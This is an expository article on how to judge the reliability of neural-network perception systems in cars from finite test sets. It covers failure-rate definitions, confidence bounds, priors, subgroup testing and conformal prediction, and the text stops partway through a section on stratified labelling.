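# Reliability of neural networks on unseen data in safety-critical cars, and why test-set size alone does not settle it

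## What does it mean for a neural network in a car to be reliable on unseen data?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into descriptions of the road scene, such as "stop sign ahead". Driver assistance functions use such networks, and so does an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Engineers test a perception network on a finite set of images for which they know the correct answers. On the road, the network receives unseen data, meaning inputs that nobody used to train or tune it, and nobody checks its answers before the car acts on them. Calling the network reliable therefore means predicting that it will fail on no more than a stated fraction of those inputs.

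### Learning from labelled images

Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, but nobody writes rules that define, in terms of pixels, what a stop sign looks like at dusk or behind a branch. Developers instead collect many images, label each one with the right answer, and let an optimisation algorithm adjust the network's parameters (usually millions of numbers) until its outputs match as many labels as possible. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, compares the result to a highly intricate regression model, a curve fitted through known points in the hope that it also runs close to the points in between. The curve usually does, but where it doesn't, the network's output is wrong.

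Developers can't fix a neural network as they would an ordinary program, by finding the faulty line and changing it, because nobody knows what the network's individual parameters mean. They can retrain the network or adjust some of its parameters, but a change that corrects the answer on one image also affects the network's outputs on others. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, encountered this problem at Fujitsu with a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. They tried to correct its errors on one kind of image at a time, such as partly hidden cars, and tested 66 settings of their repair method with ten runs each. When they rejected every repair that made a correct answer wrong in either the training data or the test data, very few repairs remained, sometimes one and sometimes none.

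Better repair methods have not removed the problem. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods and found none that repaired best while also raising accuracy and preserving the network's other properties, such as its robustness to small disturbances. An update that lowers the overall error rate can still introduce new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) counts "negative flips", images that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. In one comparison on the ImageNet image collection, an update cut the error rate on the original categories from 25.55% to 22.32%. It corrected the old network's errors on about 9.4% of the images but introduced new errors on 6.1%. The update also had to learn new categories, which makes negative flips more common,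 so retraining without new categories might cause fewer. Even so, the old network's test results do not automatically apply to the updated one.

Since some errors will always remain, developers have to measure how often they occur. A single wrong answer is little evidence of whether a network is reliable; Wiesbrock remarks that one misclassification in 10,000 cases may be perfectly satisfactory. To measure the error rate, developers divide their labelled data into three parts, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines. They use training data to fit the network's parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained network during development and to tune settings that are not learned in training, such as the network's size or when to stop training. They use testing data for an independent evaluation before the product goes on the market.

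Developers separate training, validation and test data because a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Validation scores also become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who keeps the best of fifty variants is selecting partly for luck. The test set, the labelled samples kept out of training and tuning, is meant to stand in for unseen data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers only ever have samples from the population of road scenes, so whatever they measure is an estimate.

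### A stop-sign network and its failure rate

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A car must stop at every intersection that has a stop sign, and a network classifies each camera image as showing a stop sign or not. The dangerous error is missing a sign, and the safety target allows this in at most 0.2% of the images that contain one. A network exactly at this limit would miss the sign in 2 of every 1,000 such images on average. The test set for this target needs only images that contain a stop sign, taken on public roads in Germany, where the car is supposed to drive. False alarms, where the car brakes for a sign that does not exist, can also cause accidents, but measuring them requires a separate test on images without stop signs.

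In this example, a miss is a failure. More generally, a failure is an output that is wrong in a way that matters for safety, and the testers have to define what counts as one before the test.

When a network has a 0.2% chance of failure, the randomness lies in which images the car meets. Developers freeze the network after training, so it always gives the same output for the same image, and on any particular image it is either certain to fail or certain not to. Kläs and colleagues note that existing safety standards set no probability targets for software because software fails systematically, whereas hardware also fails at random. They reply that some systematic faults always remain, especially in a network, and that one can estimate how likely the car is to encounter them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates two things an assessor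 does not know about any software: which inputs trigger a failure, and which inputs will occur in future use.

This gives the failure rate an exact meaning. Let P be a population of inputs, with P(x) the probability that the next input is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the network fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

R(P) = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

R(P) is the probability of failure on one input drawn from P. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the same formula for networks in aircraft. F depends only on the network, and P only on the road. The safety target for the stop-sign network is R(P) ≤ 0.002, where P is the population of images from public roads in Germany that contain a stop sign.

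The formula also explains why the number of known errors is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

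### The rate depends on the population

A statement such as "the network is 99.8% reliable" has no meaning unless it specifies P. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester, with 900 cats and 100 dogs, correctly measures an accuracy of 94%. Another, with 100 cats and 900 dogs, correctly measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on that mixture the network is right 90.7% of the time.

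The mix of day and night images can decide whether the stop-sign network meets its target of an R(P) no higher than 0.2%. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it misses 1 image in 1,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 5% of the images are night images, R(P) is 0.145% and the network meets the target. If 20% are, R(P) is 0.28% and the same network, with no parameters changed, does not. It meets the target only if no more than about one image in nine is a night image.

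The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Specifying the ODD is necessary, but it does not yet define a population, because the ODD may include night driving without stating what share of the driving happens at night. That share is needed for the calculation above, so Wiesbrock wants to attach probabilities to the description of the ODD. A test set is representative if it contains each kind of situation in the proportion in which it occurs in the ODD. A set made up mostly of hard cases can be useful for finding errors, but it is not representative.

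Distribution shift is any difference between the population the data came from and the population the network is used on. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, whose riders a network would generally classify as pedestrians because many data sets don't include scooters.

### Per image, per object, per encounter, per hour

The 0.2% limit applies to single images, but a driver would want to know how often the car overlooks a stop sign. Failures can be counted per image, per object (the share of labelled signs that the network missed), per encounter (one approach to one sign, which fails if the car does not recognise the sign in time) or per hour of driving. Zhao warns that these measures are not interchangeable. Converting one into another requires assumptions, and the result can vary widely depending on which are chosen. If the car judged each sign from a single image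 and passed ten stop signs an hour, a 0.2% miss rate would mean one overlooked sign every 50 hours of driving on average.

In practice a camera takes many images during one approach. Pai gives an aircraft example, in which a network checks images from a taxiing aircraft's camera for "No Entry" signs and the system warns the pilots if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of 12 successive images. To meet the safety target, the system must overlook a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai derives from this that the network may miss the sign in up to 10% of individual images. If the misses were independent, the probability of seven or more misses among twelve images would be only about 1 in 20,000.

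Successive images of the same sign are far from independent, though, as Pai acknowledges. If a sign is dirty or the sun is behind it, the network may well miss it in every image. In the extreme case, the network finds each sign either in all twelve images or in none. The miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system overlooks one sign in ten. The same per-image miss rate can therefore go with encounter failure rates that differ by a factor of about 2,000. Pai uses the independent model only to set the requirement and insists that checking whether a network meets it takes real image sequences.

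Whether a network's error matters also depends on how the rest of the car uses its output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial cars treat a stop sign, once detected, as valid until they have passed it, whereas researchers have mostly scored such systems frame by frame. In those cars, a few missed frames after the first detection do no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, drops a stopped car ahead after 9 consecutive misses. A single missed frame is harmless in that system, but 5 more misses after the drop, or 14 in a row, lead to a crash.

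In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) give figures for comparing the units on a single network. They ran an object detector for laser-scanner data on 1.4 hours of recorded driving, and they called a miss severe if it could cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries. To judge severity, they assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is stationary and their own car is travelling at the speed limit.

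| What one counts | Result for the same detector |
|---|---|
| Objects missed | about 10% |
| Frames with a severe miss | 17 of 25,200, or 0.07% |
| Frames with a severe miss, per hour | 12.1 |
| Separate severe misses, per hour | 3 in 1.4 hours, or 2.1 |

(The paper mistakenly prints the 12.1 as errors per second.) A manufacturer could quote 0.07% and a critic 10%, and both would be right. A rate per frame also doesn't distinguish one long miss from many short ones. Oboril and colleagues point out that one miss lasting 500 frames out of 1,000 gives the same rate as 100 misses of 5 frames each, although the danger is quite different.

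### A wrong output is not yet a crash

A serious perception error causes a collision only in some traffic situations. If a car fails to detect the vehicle in front, for example, no harm follows while that vehicle is pulling away. Oboril and colleagues estimated from German motorway data that about a fifth of severe misses would cause a collision. They applied this fraction to the 12.1 frames per hour and got one severe collision every 0.4 hours. This rate is for a single-sensor research detector under worst-case assumptions, and they expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do far better. The rate also depends on whether frames or separate misses are counted. If they had used the 3 separate misses instead of the 17 frames, the same recordings would have given one collision in about 2.3 hours.

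Some wrong outputs are not dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a new type of sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also orders them to stop, the car still stops. For the same reason, *The missing link* (2021) counts only hazardous misperceptions in its safety argument for a perception component. Kläs and colleagues narrow the count further by treating a miss as a violation of their target only if the component gives no warning that its answer may be wrong.

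It is imprecise to speak of "certifying" a neural network, because many other things determine whether its output leads to a collision. Authorities approve vehicles and driving systems, and normally not a network on its own. The first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, follow this pattern. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a shared method for validating vehicles equipped with an automated driving system, and the proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) covers the approval of motor vehicles with regard to these systems. A measured miss rate for stop signs can support such an approval, but only as evidence about one component.

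## What does a test of 1,000 samples show?

Suppose a tester runs the stop-sign network, which may miss at most 0.2% of signs, on 1,000 images that each contain one. The usual calculation assumes that the tester drew each image independently from the same population, so once the failure rate is known, one result doesn't help predict the next. It also assumes that the test set is representative and that every label is correct, as Kläs and colleagues do in their example. Finally, it assumes that the developers settled on the network without knowing the test images. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls this the only requirement for applying the bound. Real test sets violate these assumptions to some degree, so the numbers below are a best case, and later sections drop the assumptions.

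### A perfect score

A network with failure rate p gets one random image right with probability 1 − p, and all n independent images right with probability (1 − p)^n. If the stop-sign network has a failure rate exactly at its limit of 0.2%, it would still get all 1,000 images right by luck with probability 0.998^1000, or 13.5%.

To turn a perfect score into an upper confidence bound, the tester first decides how much luck to tolerate. Call this probability α; the usual choice is 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The bound is the value of p that solves

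(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.299%. Any network with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But the target is 0.2%, so even a perfect score on 1,000 images does not show at 95% confidence that the network meets the target.

You can estimate this bound without a calculator. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. After 300 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one.

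Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free samples that a target requires, n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive this formula for automated driving in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* and apply it to fatal accidents per kilometre, where n must be far larger because the rates are much lower.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free samples at 95% confidence | At 99.99% confidence |
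|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 4,601 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | about 9.2 million |

A failure-rate target ten times stricter needs ten times as many samples. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence cuts the accepted chance of passing by luck from one in 20 to one in 10,000, yet it only triples the number of samples. Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% in their stop-sign example. At that level, 1,000 images without a miss show only that the failure rate is below 0.92%.

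### When the network misses some signs

Few networks get a perfect score on a large test set, so the tester needs a bound that also works with failures. The number of failures among n independent samples follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k failures or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to α. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, so the zero-failure formula is just a special case.

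For an interval with upper and lower limits, the tester splits the 5% equally between them. If the test found k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%. This is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Ten misses in 1,000 images give a measured rate of 1% and a 95% interval from about 0.48% to 1.83%, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one. A tester who only needs an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that side, which lowers the limit to 1.69%.

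With ten times the data, the interval would be much narrower. If the network missed 100 of 10,000 images, it would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) advise testing handwriting recognition on at least 10,000 statistically independent characters if the expected error rate is around 1%.

By the same formula, each miss increases the number of images the tester needs. To demonstrate a miss rate of at most 0.2% at 95% confidence, the tester needs 1,497 images if the network misses none, 2,371 if it misses one and 3,146 if it misses two. As the test set grows, the highest measured rate that still supports the claim rises towards 0.2%. Kläs and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 images and 99.99% confidence, the network must miss fewer than 149, a measured rate of just under 0.15%.

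The tester has to choose one of these plans beforehand. Suppose the tester starts with 1,497 images and, if the network misses one, collects another 874 and applies the 2,371-image rule. A network with a true failure rate of exactly 0.2% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again.

### Bounds that are too loose or too tight

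Machine-learning theory often uses a simpler limit, Hoeffding's bound. It adds a fixed margin to the measured rate:

upper bound = k/n + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound has a margin of 3.9 percentage points (4.3 for a two-sided interval). After a perfect score, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3.9%, compared with 0.30% from the exact calculation. Hoeffding's bound is valid but useless for this purpose, because showing a failure rate of at most 0.2% would take about 374,000 failure-free images instead of 1,497.

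The square-root formula's margin depends only on the number of samples, so it has to be wide enough for the worst case, a network that fails half the time. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the standard deviation of a measured failure rate as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 samples, that is 1.6 percentage points at p = 50% but only 0.14 points at p = 0.2%. The exact binomial calculation accounts for this difference. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 samples, the two methods nearly agree at 90% confidence: the square-root formula gives 26% to 50%, and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. Either method is adequate at high failure rates, but for rare failures the choice of formula can matter more than the number of samples.

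The interval in most introductory statistics textbooks has the opposite fault. It is the measured rate plus or minus about two standard deviations, which are themselves computed from the measured rate. After zero failures, that gives 0% plus or minus 0%. Langford objects that a perfect score should never produce an interval of zero width, however many samples there are. The textbook interval is also unreliable when there are a few failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 samples, 79.2% with 592, and 85.2% with 954. Adding data can therefore make the interval less reliable, and the tester has no way of noticing.

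Brown and colleagues also criticize the Clopper-Pearson interval. It guarantees at least the stated coverage, but its actual coverage can be much higher, so it is wider than it needs to be. They call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still use exact intervals because the coverage cannot fall below the stated level.

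For a safety claim, that guarantee seems worth a wider interval, and the difference is often small. For ten failures in 1,000, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.54% to 1.83%. Its upper limit, the one that matters for safety, is the same as that of the guaranteed interval to two decimal places.

### What 95% confidence means

When a tester reports a failure rate "below 0.299% with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If many testers each drew 1,000 new images and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true failure rate. The result does not show a 95% chance that this network's failure rate is below 0.299%, because that rate is a fixed number, though unknown.

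This distinction matters because the share of bad networks among those that pass depends on which networks people submit. Suppose (again with invented figures) that developers submit 100 networks, of which 90 have a failure rate of 0.3% and 10 have a rate of 0.01%. Each is tested on its own set of 1,000 images. On average, about 4.5 of the 90 bad networks and about 9 of the 10 good ones get a perfect score. About a third of the perfect scores belong to networks for which the claim "below 0.299%" is false, although every tester did the calculation correctly.

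To get a probability for this particular network, you need a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the test result. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a perfect score on 1,000 images gives a 95% limit of 0.299%, practically the same as before. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%. With that prior, the limit is 0.19%, and the stop-sign network meets its target.

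Both calculations use the same images and results, so the pass comes from the prior. Statisticians consider the Jeffreys prior uninformative, and Brown and colleagues recommend the interval based on it, among others. But they find its upper limit after zero failures too small and replace it with the one from the (1 − p)^n formula. In the stop-sign case, a network with a true failure rate of exactly 0.2% would pass under the Jeffreys limit 13.5% of the time. A developer may have good grounds for a favourable prior, such as earlier tests of similar networks, but those grounds are part of the evidence, and an assessor should be able to examine them.

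### Good networks that fail the test

α limits the probability of passing a network that is not good enough. A test can also reject a network that is good enough. Quality engineers, who have long used such tests to accept or reject batches of parts, call the probability of this second mistake the producer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the maximum number of defective items c allowed in the sample. A zero-failure test is a plan with c = 0.

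Such plans often fail networks that are better than required. The test for a target of 0.1% uses 2,995 images and allows no misses. A network with a true miss rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, passes with probability 0.9999^2995, or 74%. The stop-sign test has a target of 0.2% and uses 1,497 images. A network with a true miss rate of 0.1%, twice as good as required, passes only 22% of the time.

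*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends plotting the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate before settling on a plan, because the curve makes both risks visible. The remedy is to allow some failures and test more samples. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of test cases that keeps both risks within limits:

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₀ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

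Here p₀ is the target and p is the rate the developer believes the network has. The factors z₁ and z₀ are quantiles of the normal distribution. The tolerated risk of rejecting a good network sets z₁, and the tolerated risk of accepting a bad one sets z₀. For a 5% risk, the value is 1.645. With p₀ = 0.2%, p = 0.1% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 15,750 images, and the network passes if it misses at most 22 signs.

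That is more than ten times the 1,497 images of the zero-failure test. The extra images give a good network a fair chance of passing. They don't make the safety claim stricter, since a network that fails on 0.2% of images has a 5% chance of passing either test. Without the extra images, a good network is likely to fail, and its developer will then be under some pressure to retest until it passes by chance.

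### Twenty night images

An upper bound for the whole test set applies to the average over all conditions, so it can be low even if the network does badly in one of them. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and both groups are equally common, it roughly meets the requirement on average but misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate.

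To estimate the failure rate for a subgroup, the tester must count only the samples in it. If 2% of the stop-sign images come from night driving, a representative set of 1,000 contains 20 night images. If the network gets all 20 right, the bound on its night failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. The rule of three, which is slightly less accurate for so few samples, gives 15%. A network that misses 1% of signs at night, five times the limit, would still get all 20 right 82% of the time.

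To show that the miss rate at night is below 1%, a tester needs 299 night images without a miss. If only 2% of images are taken at night, that requires almost 15,000 representative images, so it makes more sense to collect night images separately and weight the results afterwards. Rare side effects pose the same problem in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to age and gender groups within a trial.

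Checking more subgroups also makes it more likely that the network passes at least one by luck. If a tester checks 20 conditions with 299 images each, and the network's true failure rate is 1% in every condition, it has about a 64% chance of a perfect score in at least one. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of claims. Gottschalk and colleagues use it when they test several redundant networks. For 20 conditions, α drops from 5% to 0.25%, and each condition needs 597 failure-free images, or almost 12,000 in total.

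Nobody can test every possible subgroup this way, and it isn't obvious which to pick. Night, rain and dirty signs are natural candidates, but a network may have weaknesses that match no human category. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) therefore derive the groups from the network's internal structure. They apply this to obstacle detection for driverless freight trains, using the groups in a statistical test that estimates the remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit for it.

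### What 1,000 samples are enough for

Showing that a network is bad takes far less data than showing that it is good. If the stop-sign network misses six or more signs in 1,000 images, its failure rate is above 0.2% at 95% confidence, because a network with a true rate of 0.2% would miss that many only 1.6% of the time. A network with a true rate of 1% would miss at least six 93% of the time. Running 1,000 images before paying for a larger test is therefore sensible, as it catches most networks that are far from the target. However, more than half of networks with a true rate of 0.5% would miss fewer than six signs and go undetected.

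A tester can also use a thousand images to tell which of two networks is better, provided that both are tested on the same images and the difference is large enough. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. If the new network corrects 20 of the old one's misses and introduces 5 new ones, the tester can be fairly sure that it is an improvement. Were the two equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur in about 0.4% of comparisons. The method fails close to the safety target. Networks with failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1% miss two signs and one sign on average, which is too few for any statistical test to tell them apart reliably.

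Some requirements are less strict. The "No Entry" sign detector for taxiing aircraft, for instance, may miss up to 10% of individual images. A test of 1,000 independent images is more than enough to check that limit, since the detector could miss as many as 84 of them and still meet it at 95% confidence.

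## How well can 1,000 samples predict the errors on the next 10,000?

A confidence bound is a limit on the network's failure rate, but someone planning a road trial may want to know how many failures to expect. Suppose the stop-sign network missed 10 signs in 1,000 test images, and assume for now that the next 10,000 images come from the same population. The obvious forecast is 100 misses, but it is harder to work out how far the actual number may be from that.

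### A known rate and an estimated one

Even if the tester knew that the failure rate was exactly 1%, the number of misses in the next 10,000 images would still depend on which images turned up. For m new images and a failure rate p, the variance of that number is m·p(1 − p). Here the variance is 99, so the standard deviation is about 10, and about 95% of such batches would contain between 80 and 120 misses.

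But the tester has only estimated the 1%, from n = 1,000 images, and the variance of that estimate is p(1 − p)/n. Forecasting a count means multiplying the estimate by m, which multiplies its variance by m² and adds m²·p(1 − p)/n, or 990. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

standard deviation = √(m · p(1 − p) · (1 + m/n)) = √1,089 = 33.

The 95% range is now roughly 35 to 165 errors. Ten elevenths of the variance comes from the small test, and the rest comes from chance in the new batch.

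| New images | Expected misses | Standard deviation if the rate were known | Standard deviation after 10 misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 316 |

Random variation averages out in a large batch, but the error in the original estimate does not. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) shows that the uncertainty about the future failure rate can never fall below the uncertainty left by the first sample, however many images follow. For the stop-sign network, that minimum is about 0.31 percentage points on a rate of 1%. A larger test reduces the uncertainty. After 100 misses in 10,000 test images, the standard deviation for the next 10,000 would be 14 misses instead of 33.

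The formula shows where the uncertainty comes from, but it is less good for computing a prediction interval, a range for the number of failures in a future batch. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), a review, reports that intervals built by putting the measured rate into this formula have poor coverage even for large samples. After a perfect score, the formula gives a forecast of zero plus or minus zero failures, the same problem the textbook confidence interval has.

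### The beta-binomial forecast

A Bayesian forecast avoids this by averaging over all the failure rates that the test leaves plausible. The tester starts with a prior for p proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), known as a Beta(a, b) distribution. The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has a = b = ½. Observing k failures in n samples multiplies the prior by p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), so the updated distribution is Beta(k + a, n − k + b). For any given p, the number of failures Y in the next m images is binomial. Averaging those binomial probabilities over the updated distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution:

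P(Y = y) = C(m, y) · B(k + a + y, n − k + b + m − y) / B(k + a, n − k + b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution add up to one. The expected number of failures is m · (k + a)/(n + a + b).

After 10 misses in 1,000, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected 105 misses in the next 10,000, with a 95% prediction interval from about 50 to 180. The interval extends further above 105 than below it because the failure rate cannot be negative. The uniform prior gives an expected 110, so the choice of prior makes little difference here.

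After a perfect score, it matters a great deal:

| After 0 misses in 1,000, forecast for the next 10,000 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of no misses at all | 9% | 30% |
| 95% upper limit | 31 | 20 |
| Chance of more than 20 misses | 13% | 5% |

A network exactly at the 0.2% target would average 20 failures. The expected count is proportional to k + a, where k is the number of observed failures and a is the prior's contribution. With ten observed failures, k + a is 11 under one prior and 10.5 under the other. With none, it is 1 or 0.5, so it comes entirely from the prior and one forecast is twice the other. The perfect score rules out high failure rates but can't distinguish a rate of one in 5,000 from one in 500,000, so the forecast depends on how the prior weights these low rates.

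A tester who doesn't want to assume a prior can use a method that Thatcher published in 1964 and that *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* describes. If the network fails on y of the 1,000 old and 10,000 new images combined, and the tester picked the first 1,000 at random, the chance that those 1,000 contain none of the failures is about (10/11)^y. This chance stays above 5% up to y = 31, so the upper limit is 31 failures, the same as with the uniform prior. For a second batch of only 1,000 images, the chance is about (1/2)^y and the limit is 4. Multiplying the confidence bound of 0.299% by 1,000 gives about 3, which is too low because it ignores random variation in the new batch.

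### Networks that output a number

Many perception networks estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a stop sign. The size of their errors matters more than whether they make any, so the tester wants a limit that most future errors will stay below.

The simplest method is a Wilks tolerance limit, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. The tester runs the network on n independent samples and takes the largest error as the limit. This limit fails to cover 95% of future errors only if all n test errors lie below the 95th percentile of the error distribution, which has probability 0.95^n, or 4.8% for n = 59. So with 59 samples the tester can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future errors will be no larger than the largest one seen, whatever the shape of the error distribution. This is the same as the failure-free calculation, with an error above the limit counted as a failure.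 With 1,000 samples, the largest error covers at least 99.7% of future errors at the same confidence. If covering 95% is enough, the tester can use the 39th largest error instead, which gives a much tighter limit.

Split conformal prediction uses the same sorted list of errors to put an interval around each new output. For a target coverage of 1 − α = 90% and 1,000 labelled samples that played no part in training, it works as follows:

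1. Run the frozen network on the 1,000 calibration samples and record a score for each, for example the absolute error of the estimated distance.
2. Sort the scores and pick number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, here the 901st. Suppose it is 3 metres.
3. For each new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus that score. An estimate of 40 metres becomes "37 to 43 metres".

For a classifier, the same procedure gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval.

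The guarantee requires the calibration samples and the new sample to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Independent samples from one population meet this condition, but summer calibration images followed by a winter image do not. Weighted versions of the method can handle some shifts. If exchangeability holds, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%. This probability does not depend on the network's accuracy, but a poor network gets wide intervals.

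This 90% is an average in two senses. First, it is an average over calibration sets. Any particular set of 1,000 samples fixes one threshold, which may cover more or less than 90% of future outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this coverage follows a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) (or better, if some scores are tied). For 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) calculates that about 96% of calibration sets give a coverage between 88% and 92%.

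For a finite batch of new inputs, chance adds to the spread. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution, again a beta-binomial. On average, about 1,000 of the next 10,000 intervals would miss the true value, with a standard deviation of 99. If the coverage were known to be exactly 90%, the standard deviation would be 30.

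*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the conformal guarantee controls only the mean realised coverage, not how often an unlucky calibration set leaves coverage well below target. A safety engineer will usually care about those unlucky sets. Setting the threshold at the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st makes it a tolerance limit, which covers at least 90% of future errors with 95% confidence.

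*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says 1,000 calibration samples are enough for most purposes. That seems right for a 90% coverage target, but safety targets are often stricter. If at most 0.2% of intervals may miss the true value, the threshold is the second largest of the 1,000 scores, and in about 9% of calibrations the actual miss rate will be more than double the target. If the target miss rate is below about 0.1%, the method can't produce a finite interval from 1,000 samples.

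The 90% is also an average over situations. If the intervals cover 92% of daytime distances but only 52% of nighttime distances, and 5% of the images are taken at night, overall coverage is 90%. Calibrating separately for each condition corrects this but requires enough samples from each condition. A representative set of 1,000 would contain about 50 night images, so coverage at night would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

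*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses conformal prediction to produce intervals for how well a vehicle will follow its planned motion. The intervals remain valid even if the underlying predictor is crude. However, the data came from a simulator, and according to the paper, only tests on real vehicles can show whether the intervals hold on the road.

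### When the new images are available but unlabelled

We have so far assumed that the 10,000 images are yet to be recorded, but often the developer already has them, because cars record images far faster than people can label them. Suppose the images show approaches to junctions and nobody has checked which ones contain a stop sign. A failure here is any wrong answer, either a missed sign or a false alarm. The developer can pay for 1,000 labels and wants to know how many of the 10,000 images the network gets wrong.

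The baseline is to label 1,000 images at random. If the network fails on 100 of the 10,000, the estimate has a standard error of about 30 failures. To do better, the developer needs some idea of which images the network fails on.

**Stratified labelling** divides the images into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose the network reports high confidence on 9,000 images and fails on 0.2% of them, and low confidence on 1,000 and fails on 8.2% (invented figures, which give 18 + 82 = 100 failures). If W_h is the share of images in stratum h, and k_h of the n_h labelled images there are failures, the estimated failure rate is

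R = Σ W_h · k_h/n_h.

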